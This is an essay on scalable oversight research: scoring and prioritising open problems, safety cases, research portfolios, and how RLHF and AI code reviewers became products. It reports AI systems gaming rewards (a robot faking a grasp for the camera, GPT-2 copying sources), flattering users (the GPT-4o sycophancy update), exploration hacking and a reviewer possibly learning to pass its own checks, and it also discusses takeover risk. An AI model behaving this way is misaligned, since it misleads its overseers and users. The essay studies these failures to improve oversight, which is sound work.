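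Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that theoretical work is harder to automate than experiments because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. This seems to contradict Irving, but both can be right, because Cotton-Barratt is mainly talking about deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, whereas Irving is talking about proving statements that somebody has already made precise. Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate experiments anyway, since the skills overlap heavily with those needed to make models more capable. He would therefore put more effort into specifying what the experiments should measure, which seems sensible given how quickly Wen's agents exploited a measure that experienced researchers had tried to protect.

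### Which open questions have a usable score

A usable score has to be practical to calculate many times and hard to raise without real progress. Several open questions about oversight almost have such a score.

| Question | Possible score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which debate rules stop players from hacking the judge? | The policy's accuracy on hidden answers late in training | The best rules may suit only one judge |
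| How thorough should a critic be? | Accuracy of the policy trained with that critic | Needs tasks with known answers |
| Does a chain of supervising models amplify the first judge's bias? | How much of the planted bias remains in the last model | A planted bias may be unusually simple |
| How much human checking does a model with a false theory need? | Number of true labels needed to correct it | The researchers chose the false theory |
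| Does an examiner's report help a weak judge? | The judge's verdicts with and without the report | The report may become unreliable once it affects the reward |
| Can the estimator in prover-estimator debate use less computing power? | A proof that a computer can check | The definitions may not fit real arguments |

Debate rules are a good candidate for a search because word limits, penalties and speaking orders can be combined in so many ways, but each attempt is fairly expensive. At the roughly $250 that Wells and colleagues report for a short training run, $18,000 would pay for about 70 runs, not counting the cost of the agents. Chen's agents tried about twice that many methods for each failure. A team could have agents screen rules by choosing among sampled arguments, then train only with the most promising rules, although this might discard rules that help only during training.

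Some other questions can be scored well, but only through slow human work. A team needs readers to test whether splitting a 200-page report into smaller questions helps them, and lawyers to estimate how stable legal arguments are. Agents could prepare the reports, plant the errors and analyse the results, but they can't speed up the participants' reading. Replacing the participants with models would bring back the question of whether models and people make the same mistakes.

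There is no trustworthy way yet to score how well an AI system judges research proposals or chooses a definition of honesty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring agents against research that people have already finished. An agent could receive the notes and code from a project completed after its training data ends, and then try to reach the project's conclusions. This tests real scientific judgment, but the supply of suitable projects shrinks each time a developer trains a model on newer data. The method also favours questions that researchers managed to settle, which may be easier to judge than open ones.

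They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with an agent's help. The share of errors found is a clear score, and agents could search for review methods that raise it. However, the hidden errors would all be ones that the first team's agent knew how to make on purpose, and an honest agent's worst mistakes may be ones that it can't recognise itself.

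## How researchers choose what to work on

A research question can score well and still not be worth answering. A team that can staff only one project has to guess in advance which result would help most. Some researchers ask experts. Others compare published results, list open problems, work backwards from an argument that a system is safe, or fund many different ideas. These methods favour different kinds of research.

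### Asking experts

In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Expert Survey*, the first attempt to score the whole field. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research on importance and tractability. The specialists favoured early warning and monitoring. According to the conference abstract, the most promising areas included tests for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks and deception, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and "advancing agent oversight".

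Some form of oversight is therefore among the experts' favourites, but this supports methods like debate less than it seems to. Most of the other favourites concern detecting risks, so the experts may have been thinking mainly of monitoring agents at work. A company could monitor its agents well and still train them on unreliable judgments of their work.

The sample also limits how finely anyone can rank the areas, because each expert in IAPS's *Expert Survey* rated only part of the list. Suppose each expert rated 20 areas on a five-point scale, giving each area about ten ratings. If ratings typically differed from an area's average by a point, that average would be uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. If the 105 averages were spread evenly between 3 and 4.5, about 40 areas would lie within that margin of any area in the middle. A survey of this size can separate the top of the list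 from the bottom, but not the 20th area from the 40th.

A single ranking also has to combine the ratings for importance and tractability. A problem rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability has the same average as one rated 3.5 for both, but a funder might want to spend years on groundwork for the first and start on the second immediately. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a newer exercise that covers security rather than scalable oversight, avoids combining ratings by giving separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. It drew on more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities were basic ones, such as shared resources and common practices for responding to incidents.

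Ratings of tractability also go out of date quickly. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study gave their ratings before AI agents could spend five days searching for better training methods on their own.

### Comparing the published results

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, compared the evidence for debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step grading, and concluded that it is "premature to rank these methods for production agents". A team that wants to choose among them based on evidence rather than opinion may not yet be able to.

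One reason is that the methods require different things from the supervisor. Step-by-step grading relies on checkable steps, which open-ended work often lacks. Most results for step-by-step grading are from mathematics and code, while the review calls the evidence for debate "primarily theoretical".

That undersells debate, since researchers have run experiments with judges for years. The review also covers work only up to about mid-2026, so it leaves out Google DeepMind's debate training experiment from August. It is a broad survey of AI agents, from privacy to European law, with only three paragraphs on scalable oversight.

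Its conclusion still seems right. The DeepMind experiment did not compare debate with decomposition or involve agents working on long tasks. To rank the methods, a team would have to test each with the same policy, judge, tasks and computing budget. Even then, the ranking might change with the judge, because a critic that greatly helps a weak judge may barely help a strong one.

### Lists of open problems

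Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe research directions they thought were important, then sorted the answers into categories. It wanted work that researchers can do today and that will help AI developers make future systems safe. It calls the result a "tasting menu". The directions are not in order of priority, and the team isn't necessarily working on them.

The section on scalable oversight distinguishes three problems with a training signal. It may be noisy because the questions are hard, it may be expensive because only specialists can supply it, or it may contain systematic errors that the model learns to exploit. Anthropic considers the last of these the most challenging and proposes a way to study it:

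1. Take a model and a task with a correct reward.
2. Deliberately add systematic errors to the reward.
3. Make sure the model understands the errors, for instance by explaining some of them in its instructions.
4. Train the model on the flawed reward, with or without an oversight method such as debate.
5. Score the trained model with the correct reward.

The third step distinguishes this from most experiments on reward hacking, in which the policy has to find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. A very capable model might be able to identify them from the start. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who knows which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. A small team could imitate that situation by telling a current model about the errors, without waiting for a model that could work them out.

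A list like this suggests many experiments but gives little help in choosing between them. It also depends on what one company's researchers happened to think of, and the question they started from favours work with an obvious use. But it can help outside teams avoid duplicating the company's work, since Anthropic says the list includes many directions where it would like to see progress but can't invest in the work itself.

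### Working backwards from a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team chooses problems by working backward from the safety case that a developer would need to make. It sketches this case for a proposed method and looks for claims that nobody can yet support. It then turns these gaps into well-defined problems and funds people to solve them, preferably experts in other fields who don't already work on alignment.

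In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau gives an example based on debate. To claim that a model is safe to use on certain problems, a developer has to show that training reached the best strategy in the debate game. Training may not reach it if the model holds back, which is called exploration hacking, so this becomes a problem to solve.

People from different fields can work on scalable oversight. Specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, could study whether a model that seems to have stopped improving would still be stable if its weights changed slightly. Interpretability researchers could look for "bad contexts", which are inputs that make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave. Neither group needs to know much about debate, and debate researchers can work on the rules of debate while assuming that someone else will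 deal with bad contexts. UK AISI thinks there are already enough open problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

The obvious risk is that the method at the top of the safety case won't work. Pfau expects that a team could replace debate with another oversight method and still face the same subproblems. One commenter on the agenda, who doesn't expect debate to succeed, agreed that solving many of them would be useful anyway. Exploration hacking, for example, could affect almost any method that uses reinforcement learning. But narrower problems, such as how much computing power the estimator needs in prover-estimator debate, matter only if someone uses that protocol.

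UK AISI also considers tractability. It began with honesty partly because an honest system could say whether a plan would cause harm, and could help with other alignment research without sabotaging it. It also thinks honesty is easier to define than other goals and can sometimes be checked, and several research programmes already aim at it. UK AISI acknowledges that an honest AI doing research could still be wrong.

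### The pull of easy problems

UK AISI uses safety cases because the most useful project depends on what everyone else is doing, and the connections between projects are hard to see. It warns that researchers therefore drift towards problems that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" and neglect others that matter more to the system as a whole.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safety case for debate needs four independent claims to hold, and the table gives the chance of each. The chance that all four hold is 8.1%. The last column shows what the 8.1% becomes if a project raises the chance of one claim by ten percentage points.

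| Claim | Chance that it holds | Chance for the whole case after the project |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards correct answers | 90% | 9.0% |
| Training finds the best strategy | 20% | 12.2% |
| The model behaves the same way after deployment | 50% | 9.7% |
| Being right most of the time is enough | 90% | 9.0% |

A theorist who perfects the rules of the game adds 0.9 points to the total, while a team that makes the same progress on training adds about 4.1. The value of progress in one area also depends on progress in the others. If the training team later raised its claim to 80%, ten points of progress on behaviour after deployment would add four times as much to the total as before.

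A team can sometimes do more good by working on a claim other than the weakest. In the example, progress on training is worth 4.5 times as much as progress on the rules, so a team should still choose the rules if progress on training takes more than 4.5 times as much work. Choosing the easier problem is a mistake only when researchers haven't considered how much it contributes. UK AISI doesn't attach numbers to its own sketches. Any numbers would be guesses, but even rough ones would help a funder notice that nobody is working on a weak claim.

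In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wishes the typical AI safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems, and thinks jobs and funding reward people for not doing so. Newcomers also have to choose from the projects on offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorted projects from four training programmes by theme and describes each as more like a bet than an item on a menu. If mentors mostly offer projects in their own specialities, the next group of researchers may leave the same gaps.

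Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disagreed with Braun's view that ambition deserves encouragement for its own sake. He was glad that people had pursued the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano heads. But he thinks efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks were probably bad for the field, because the people involved could have done something more useful. He also thinks an air of ambition made the research worse. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work that could help within 18 months, as he wanted. A neglected problem may be important, or researchers may have avoided it because they could see that it wouldn't lead anywhere.

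### A portfolio of bets

Resolution says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so it plans to pursue several at once, any of which would increase confidence in alignment if it worked. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (how a model's character affects its behaviour), agent foundations and philosophy.

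Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a non-profit that works on singular learning theory. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. The grant will pay for researchers, AI systems to help them, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. It took six weeks to negotiate, from first conversation to confirmation.

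The case for a portfolio is partly arithmetic. If an organisation makes six independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. Now suppose all six bets are on theory, there is a 50% chance that theory cannot influence real neural networks in time, and each bet otherwise has a 20% chance of success. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 37%, and adding more theoretical bets could not raise it above 50%.

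Resolution's bets probably share a risk of this kind. In its launch post, Resolution acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models. Running experiments alongside the theory should reduce that risk but not remove it.

Resolution also expects its areas to help each other, which a simple calculation leaves out. Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, debate is useless if training never finds that strategy, and learning theory might show which strategies training can find. Learning theory might also reveal when developers can most easily influence a model's behaviour, but oversight is needed to work out what that behaviour should be. Resolution plans to work with other groups, but it argues that science moves fastest when talented people share a building and talk regularly. Separate groups that share ideas every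 six months would do so only about six times in three years.

Concentrating so much in one place has drawbacks. Resolution admits it may take experienced researchers away from other new organisations, and it has few openings for people early in their careers. Its research directors' considerable freedom should preserve some variety, but they all report to Irving. They will also need to decide when to abandon an approach. The grant's conditions concern staff and computing rather than results, so they won't force that decision.

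The organisation justifies its bets mainly by what others neglect. It believes that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Similarly, Irving thinks the next safety researcher would usually do more good in a government or a non-profit, because companies already have many. He has an interest in saying so, since Resolution is hiring, but that doesn't undermine his point about diminishing returns.

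### What happens past human ability

Behind these choices is a disagreement about how well evidence from present models will apply to much stronger ones.

The large AI companies mostly study their strongest models. Irving describes their strategy as training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour so that they can correct it. This approach finds real faults in the systems people use. It should keep working if each generation of models is only slightly harder to supervise than the last.

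Not everyone at these companies is confident that it will. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he is still very worried about future models.

Irving expects a discontinuity once models surpass human ability. In his thought experiment, a perfectly aligned superintelligence goes back in time to supervise its own training, which he thinks would work, possibly even with today's algorithms. In practice, the supervisor has to be an earlier, less reliable model. If that model is good enough, each generation may bring the next closer to good behaviour, but otherwise reward hacking may get worse with each generation. With some algorithms, training may never reach a good outcome, however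 well it begins.

Irving therefore sees research as "buying the future", or finding ways to study superintelligence before it exists. Companies do this by using models as close to superintelligence as possible. A second way is to design a small experiment around an obstacle expected to appear later. Anthropic's proposal to explain a judge's errors to a model would be a good example. A third is to describe the future system mathematically. Irving wants more of the second and third because he thinks companies do hardly any theory, and because their strongest models have not yet reached the break.

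AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people could not, such as the Erdős unit distance problem, with no obvious break in their behaviour, but this is little evidence about work that nobody can check, because people could check the answer. Irving's alternatives are also limited, since an experiment or a theorem can only include obstacles that somebody has thought of. The two approaches fail in different ways, which is a good reason to fund both.

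Christiano is somewhere between the two. He expects better graders to help for a few generations, but thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 conversation, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI.

This makes near-term work on graders more important, because those graders would help judge the AI systems looking for the solution. But a weakness of the plan is that alignment research involves many fuzzy judgments, which graders handle worst. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher than 10% if developers go at full speed without burdensome precautions.

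Eliezer Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf published a transcript in November. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky first said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed how Resolution could make a difference, and after that scalable oversight in detail.

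If Yudkowsky is right, choosing between debate and decomposition matters much less than preventing anyone from building the system. Irving doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now. Christiano, too, wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. The three disagree more about whether the technical problem can be solved in time than about whether more time would help.

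Research that uncovers obstacles could therefore be useful whoever is right. Resolution lists finding obstacles as one of its aims, and says it stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it "might need to yell". If a team found that most real scientific arguments are too unstable to be judged reliably through debate, companies would know not to depend on debate for that work, Resolution could fund another approach instead, and people who want governments to intervene could cite a specific technical failure.

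## From research result to product

However researchers choose their projects, an oversight method helps nobody until a company trains or checks its models with it. Companies might find good methods without much help, by building products and fixing whatever customers complain about. The argument that research has to come first has three steps:

1. Engineers can make a specified method cheap and reliable, but someone has to tell them which method to build. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is a huge space of possible oversight algorithms, and that companies mostly search it by trying things and keeping what works.
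2. Some failures appear only under heavy training, or on work beyond human ability, so customers will not report them in time.
3. Once a company has built its data collection, software and staff around one method, replacing it is expensive.

The second step matters most. Irving illustrates it with the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. By his account, some versions trained against themselves until they had an apparently superhuman rating, then lost badly to a human, and the team adjusted something and tried again. Developers sooner or later notice when a model is too weak to use, but they have no such reason to notice when a model does useful work and misleads them where they can't check.

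Two methods have already gone from safety research to commercial products, so their histories are a partial test of the argument.

### RLHF, from a backflip to ChatGPT

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to flip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

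Early RLHF researchers ran into reward hacking almost at once. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. Researchers knew RLHF's basic weakness about five years before ChatGPT was released.

Getting the method to work on language took longer. Irving recalls that Alec Radford and Paul Christiano had tried it by the summer of 2017 without success. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a team that included all three got it working on GPT-2 two years later. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model a style of writing, but summarisation took 60,000. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so those in a hurry could safely pick whichever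 summary copied the source, and the model learned to copy. In its summaries of news articles, only 2.5% of sentences were new, compared with 91.7% before this training. But the researchers judged 29 out of 30 of the summaries accurate, against 6 out of 30 from the original model.

A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. The labellers had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The failure did little harm in a research setting, but the researchers suggested letting any labeller stop a run that was going wrong.

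OpenAI gave customers access to an early version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF, in January 2021 and made its successors the default a year later. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

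Customers supplied prompts that the researchers could not have invented. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to these prompts over those of two models trained mostly on academic datasets, and OpenAI concluded that such datasets don't represent how people use language models. InstructGPT had the advantage of training on the same kind of prompts, which shows why it was useful to have prompts from customers.

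ChatGPT followed later in 2022, trained in nearly the same way. At launch, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model was often too wordy. It attributed this partly to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues", another name for reward hacking.

This history supports the first step of the argument. Researchers found the method and spent several years making it work before there was anything to sell. But OpenAI shipped it before they had solved reward hacking, because that known flaw was tolerable in a chatbot, and then used the product to improve the method. The history is weaker evidence for the third step. Companies still use RLHF, which might mean that it is hard to replace or simply that it works well enough.

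### Critiques, from CriticGPT to code review

CriticGPT caught many bugs that paid reviewers missed, but it never became a product in that form. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI designed it for simpler tasks and that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their own reviewer, part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Most earlier tools were given only the changed lines. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run the code. Training it specifically for review improved its reviews further.

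The team also had to teach the reviewer when to keep quiet, since programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each *C* is a cost. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is then worth posting only if it has a better than 37.5% chance of being right. If the problem would cost only five minutes, the comment is not worth posting even when it is certainly right.

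This is why Trębacz and colleagues advise against shipping the model that supplies the reward in training. Oversensitivity is acceptable in a reward model because no programmer has to read its false alarms. A reward model can also use extra information about what the task required, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended. A good critic for training is therefore not necessarily a good product, or vice versa.

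By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Anthropic launched a competing tool in March 2026, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a live service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

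These figures mostly measure whether programmers accept the reviewer's comments. A programmer who changes the code after a comment may be acting on a bad comment, and one who doesn't mark a finding as incorrect may not have checked it. Neither company reports what share of all bugs its reviewer misses, which would be very hard to find out. If a company trained its reviewer using acceptance as the reward, the reviewer could learn to write comments that busy programmers accept, whether or not they are correct.

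*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a later test at OpenAI that used planted problems. Teams could write down rules that experienced colleagues know from memory, for example that nobody may rename a certain notification because another service relies on it. With such rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for the baseline. The gain probably comes more from the information in the rules than from a better critic. No laboratory could have supplied that information in advance, since it depends on each customer's code.

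Codex uses the same model to write and review code, which raises the more interesting question for scalable oversight of whether a model can check its own work. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex had written the whole pull request, compared with 53% when people had written the code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective, but they write that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the model is learning to get past its own checks. As they reduced the reviewer's thinking time, its detection of known bugs also fell faster in code written by Codex than in code written by people.

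More than 100,000 reviews a day have not settled that question, and another 100,000 probably won't. A controlled experiment with planted bugs might.

### What customers notice

The best reply to the research-first argument is that small experiments also miss problems. In a talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz (2025) reported that real use had revealed complications absent from fixed benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in 2026 staff tried out a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its tests had not covered, so the company paused access and built new tests. Even Irving, who trained models at two of these companies, says it is very valuable to learn from users that a kind of task is missing from the training data.

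Products also fund research, and code review has a ready market because AI now writes so much code. Code output per engineer at Anthropic tripled in a year, and an average review with its tool costs $15 to $25. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers question the price and the 20-minute wait, and a team with 50 pull requests a day would spend about $1,000 daily. But a customer that has suffered an expensive failure may accept the price and the wait. An engineering manager at the monitoring company Datadog puts preventing incidents ahead of saving time, according to OpenAI's account of the company.

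An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is an awkward case for both sides. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was obvious by Sunday, and the company began restoring the old version on Monday.

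Two days of real use thus exposed a fault that every formal test had missed, which is a point for deployment. But users' approval had helped to cause the fault, and the approval of the trial users persuaded OpenAI to overrule its own experts. The company already had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and had not yet made it part of the checks before a release. So there was relevant research, and it hadn't reached the people who needed it. (The quick rollback doesn't count against the third step of the argument, because OpenAI replaced one version of a model and kept the method that had trained it.)

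Flattery is also a fault that people can see. When OpenAI had AI judges look for misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, some of what they found seemed imperceptible to users, who don't report problems they can't see. A company that does hear about a problem may fix only that instance. Discussing OpenAI's long-task model, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, said that iteration can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". Reward hacking looks like an example. Irving points out that companies have tried very hard to get rid of it, but the models they release still do it.

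The research-first argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, since many good products, including both code reviewers, owe as much to users as to researchers. The argument is much stronger for mistakes that users like or can't detect, which are the mistakes scalable oversight is meant to catch.

### Why companies may not do this research themselves

Even if customers can't report these failures, a company could look for them itself. Resolution doubts that companies will do enough of this, because it thinks their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches. A researcher may join a company on the promise of pursuing something different, but Resolution thinks it is hard to resist being drawn into urgent work on current models. It expects to face the same pressure itself and hopes that a habit of pursuing varied approaches from the start will counteract it.

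Irving's explanation for the lack of theory is more sympathetic. Machine learning has advanced through experiments for decades, and people at the companies see experiments succeed every day, so they have little reason to try anything else. He also gives some evidence against the charge of uniformity. Anthropic trains its models' character mostly through explanation and general virtues, with a few hard rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. The companies have also chosen quite different safeguards against misuse, so they seem to agree more about what counts as evidence than about what to build.

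Resolution offers no count of projects, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Google DeepMind's debate experiment, which had no product attached, is an obvious exception. But the two histories suggest how research could narrow without anyone choosing it. Critique of code got repository access, dedicated training and a sales page because the companies' own engineers were short of reviewers. Critique of research proposals is closer to the hard problem but has no comparable customer. The shift of Anthropic's interpretability team towards nearer-term tools makes sense for that team, but it adds to the pattern.

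### From a proof to a company's training run

Irving wants outside researchers to fill the gap in stages. Theorists first define a simplified model of an obstacle and prove that one algorithm fails on it and another succeeds. A small experiment then reproduces both outcomes with real networks. Finally, the researchers take the proof and the experiment to a company and tell it to "try to replicate it on your stack", meaning its own training system.

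He doesn't expect outsiders to deliver a finished method, because much of a company's training system is hidden from them. They can identify a promising family of algorithms but can't tune the details. They may also be unable to test on the strongest models, since Resolution expects companies to withhold these from groups without good security. The company therefore has to run the last experiment itself, and it will do so only if the earlier experiments ensure that it would learn something from a failure.

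Neither RLHF nor code review took this route, as both began with experiments and no proof. That is a fair reason to doubt the first stage, though Irving would reply that this is exactly why nobody knows whether either method will keep working. The later stages don't depend on the answer. Whether a method starts from a theorem or a hunch, a company needs at least four things before it can take over:

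- *A written protocol.* This has to include details that look trivial. OpenAI's labellers taught GPT-2 to copy because nobody had told them to penalise it, and DeepMind's debate training collapsed until the team limited the length of critiques. A company that tried debate without that limit would probably conclude that debate doesn't work.
- *A test for a known failure.* The company should be able to run it on its own model and see the method fail when someone removes the important part. The testbed that Anthropic proposes, with deliberate errors in a correct reward, would suit this well because a company could use it without showing its model to anyone. OpenAI had no such test for flattery in April 2025.
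- *A cost figure.* It should cover computing power, human labour and delay, and state how each grows with the length of the task.
- *A result under training pressure.* A critic that does well on a fixed set of answers may fail once a policy has had thousands of attempts to get past it. The researchers should continue training well beyond the point where the ordinary method breaks down, and publish the whole curve rather than the best point on it.

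The fourth is most often missing because it is the most expensive. A company is also least likely to reconstruct it from customer feedback, since a policy that has learned to exploit its judge's errors produces work that looks better than before.

### If the safer method is slower

A method can meet all four conditions and still have drawbacks that keep developers from using it. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem with InstructGPT, which did worse on some academic tests after training on customers' tasks. The company called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a technique that made models worse at things people cared about. It largely solved the problem by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training.

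Irving thinks aligning much stronger models could be more expensive. He told 80,000 Hours that the algorithms that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and mentioned "2–10x slower" as a slowdown that developers might accept during a temporary pause. He gave the figure as an illustration and didn't specify which part of development would slow down. The overall effect depends on how much of the work is affected. If a method affects a share *f* of the computing power used in training and multiplies the computing power needed for that part by *s*, the total is multiplied by 1 + *f*(*s* − 1).

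| Share of training affected | Total cost if 2 times slower | Total cost if 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.18 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 5.5 times |

The first row roughly matches InstructGPT, whose extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, so even a tenfold slowdown would have been manageable. A company that spends half its training budget on reinforcement learning would face the second row. In a close race, it would be unlikely to accept training that cost 5.5 times as much without some assurance that its competitors were doing the same. Irving thinks even slight government pressure to coordinate could determine whether such a company accepts the cost.

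Methods also become more efficient after a handover, since engineers are good at optimizing a specified method. A method that is ten times too slow in a research paper may deserve a company's attention if the cause is inefficient software or an oversized critic. It deserves less if the inefficiency is inherent. Li and colleagues, for example, proved that some debates need a number of human judgments that grows exponentially with their depth. Researchers who report the resources a method needs should therefore say whether better engineering could reduce them.
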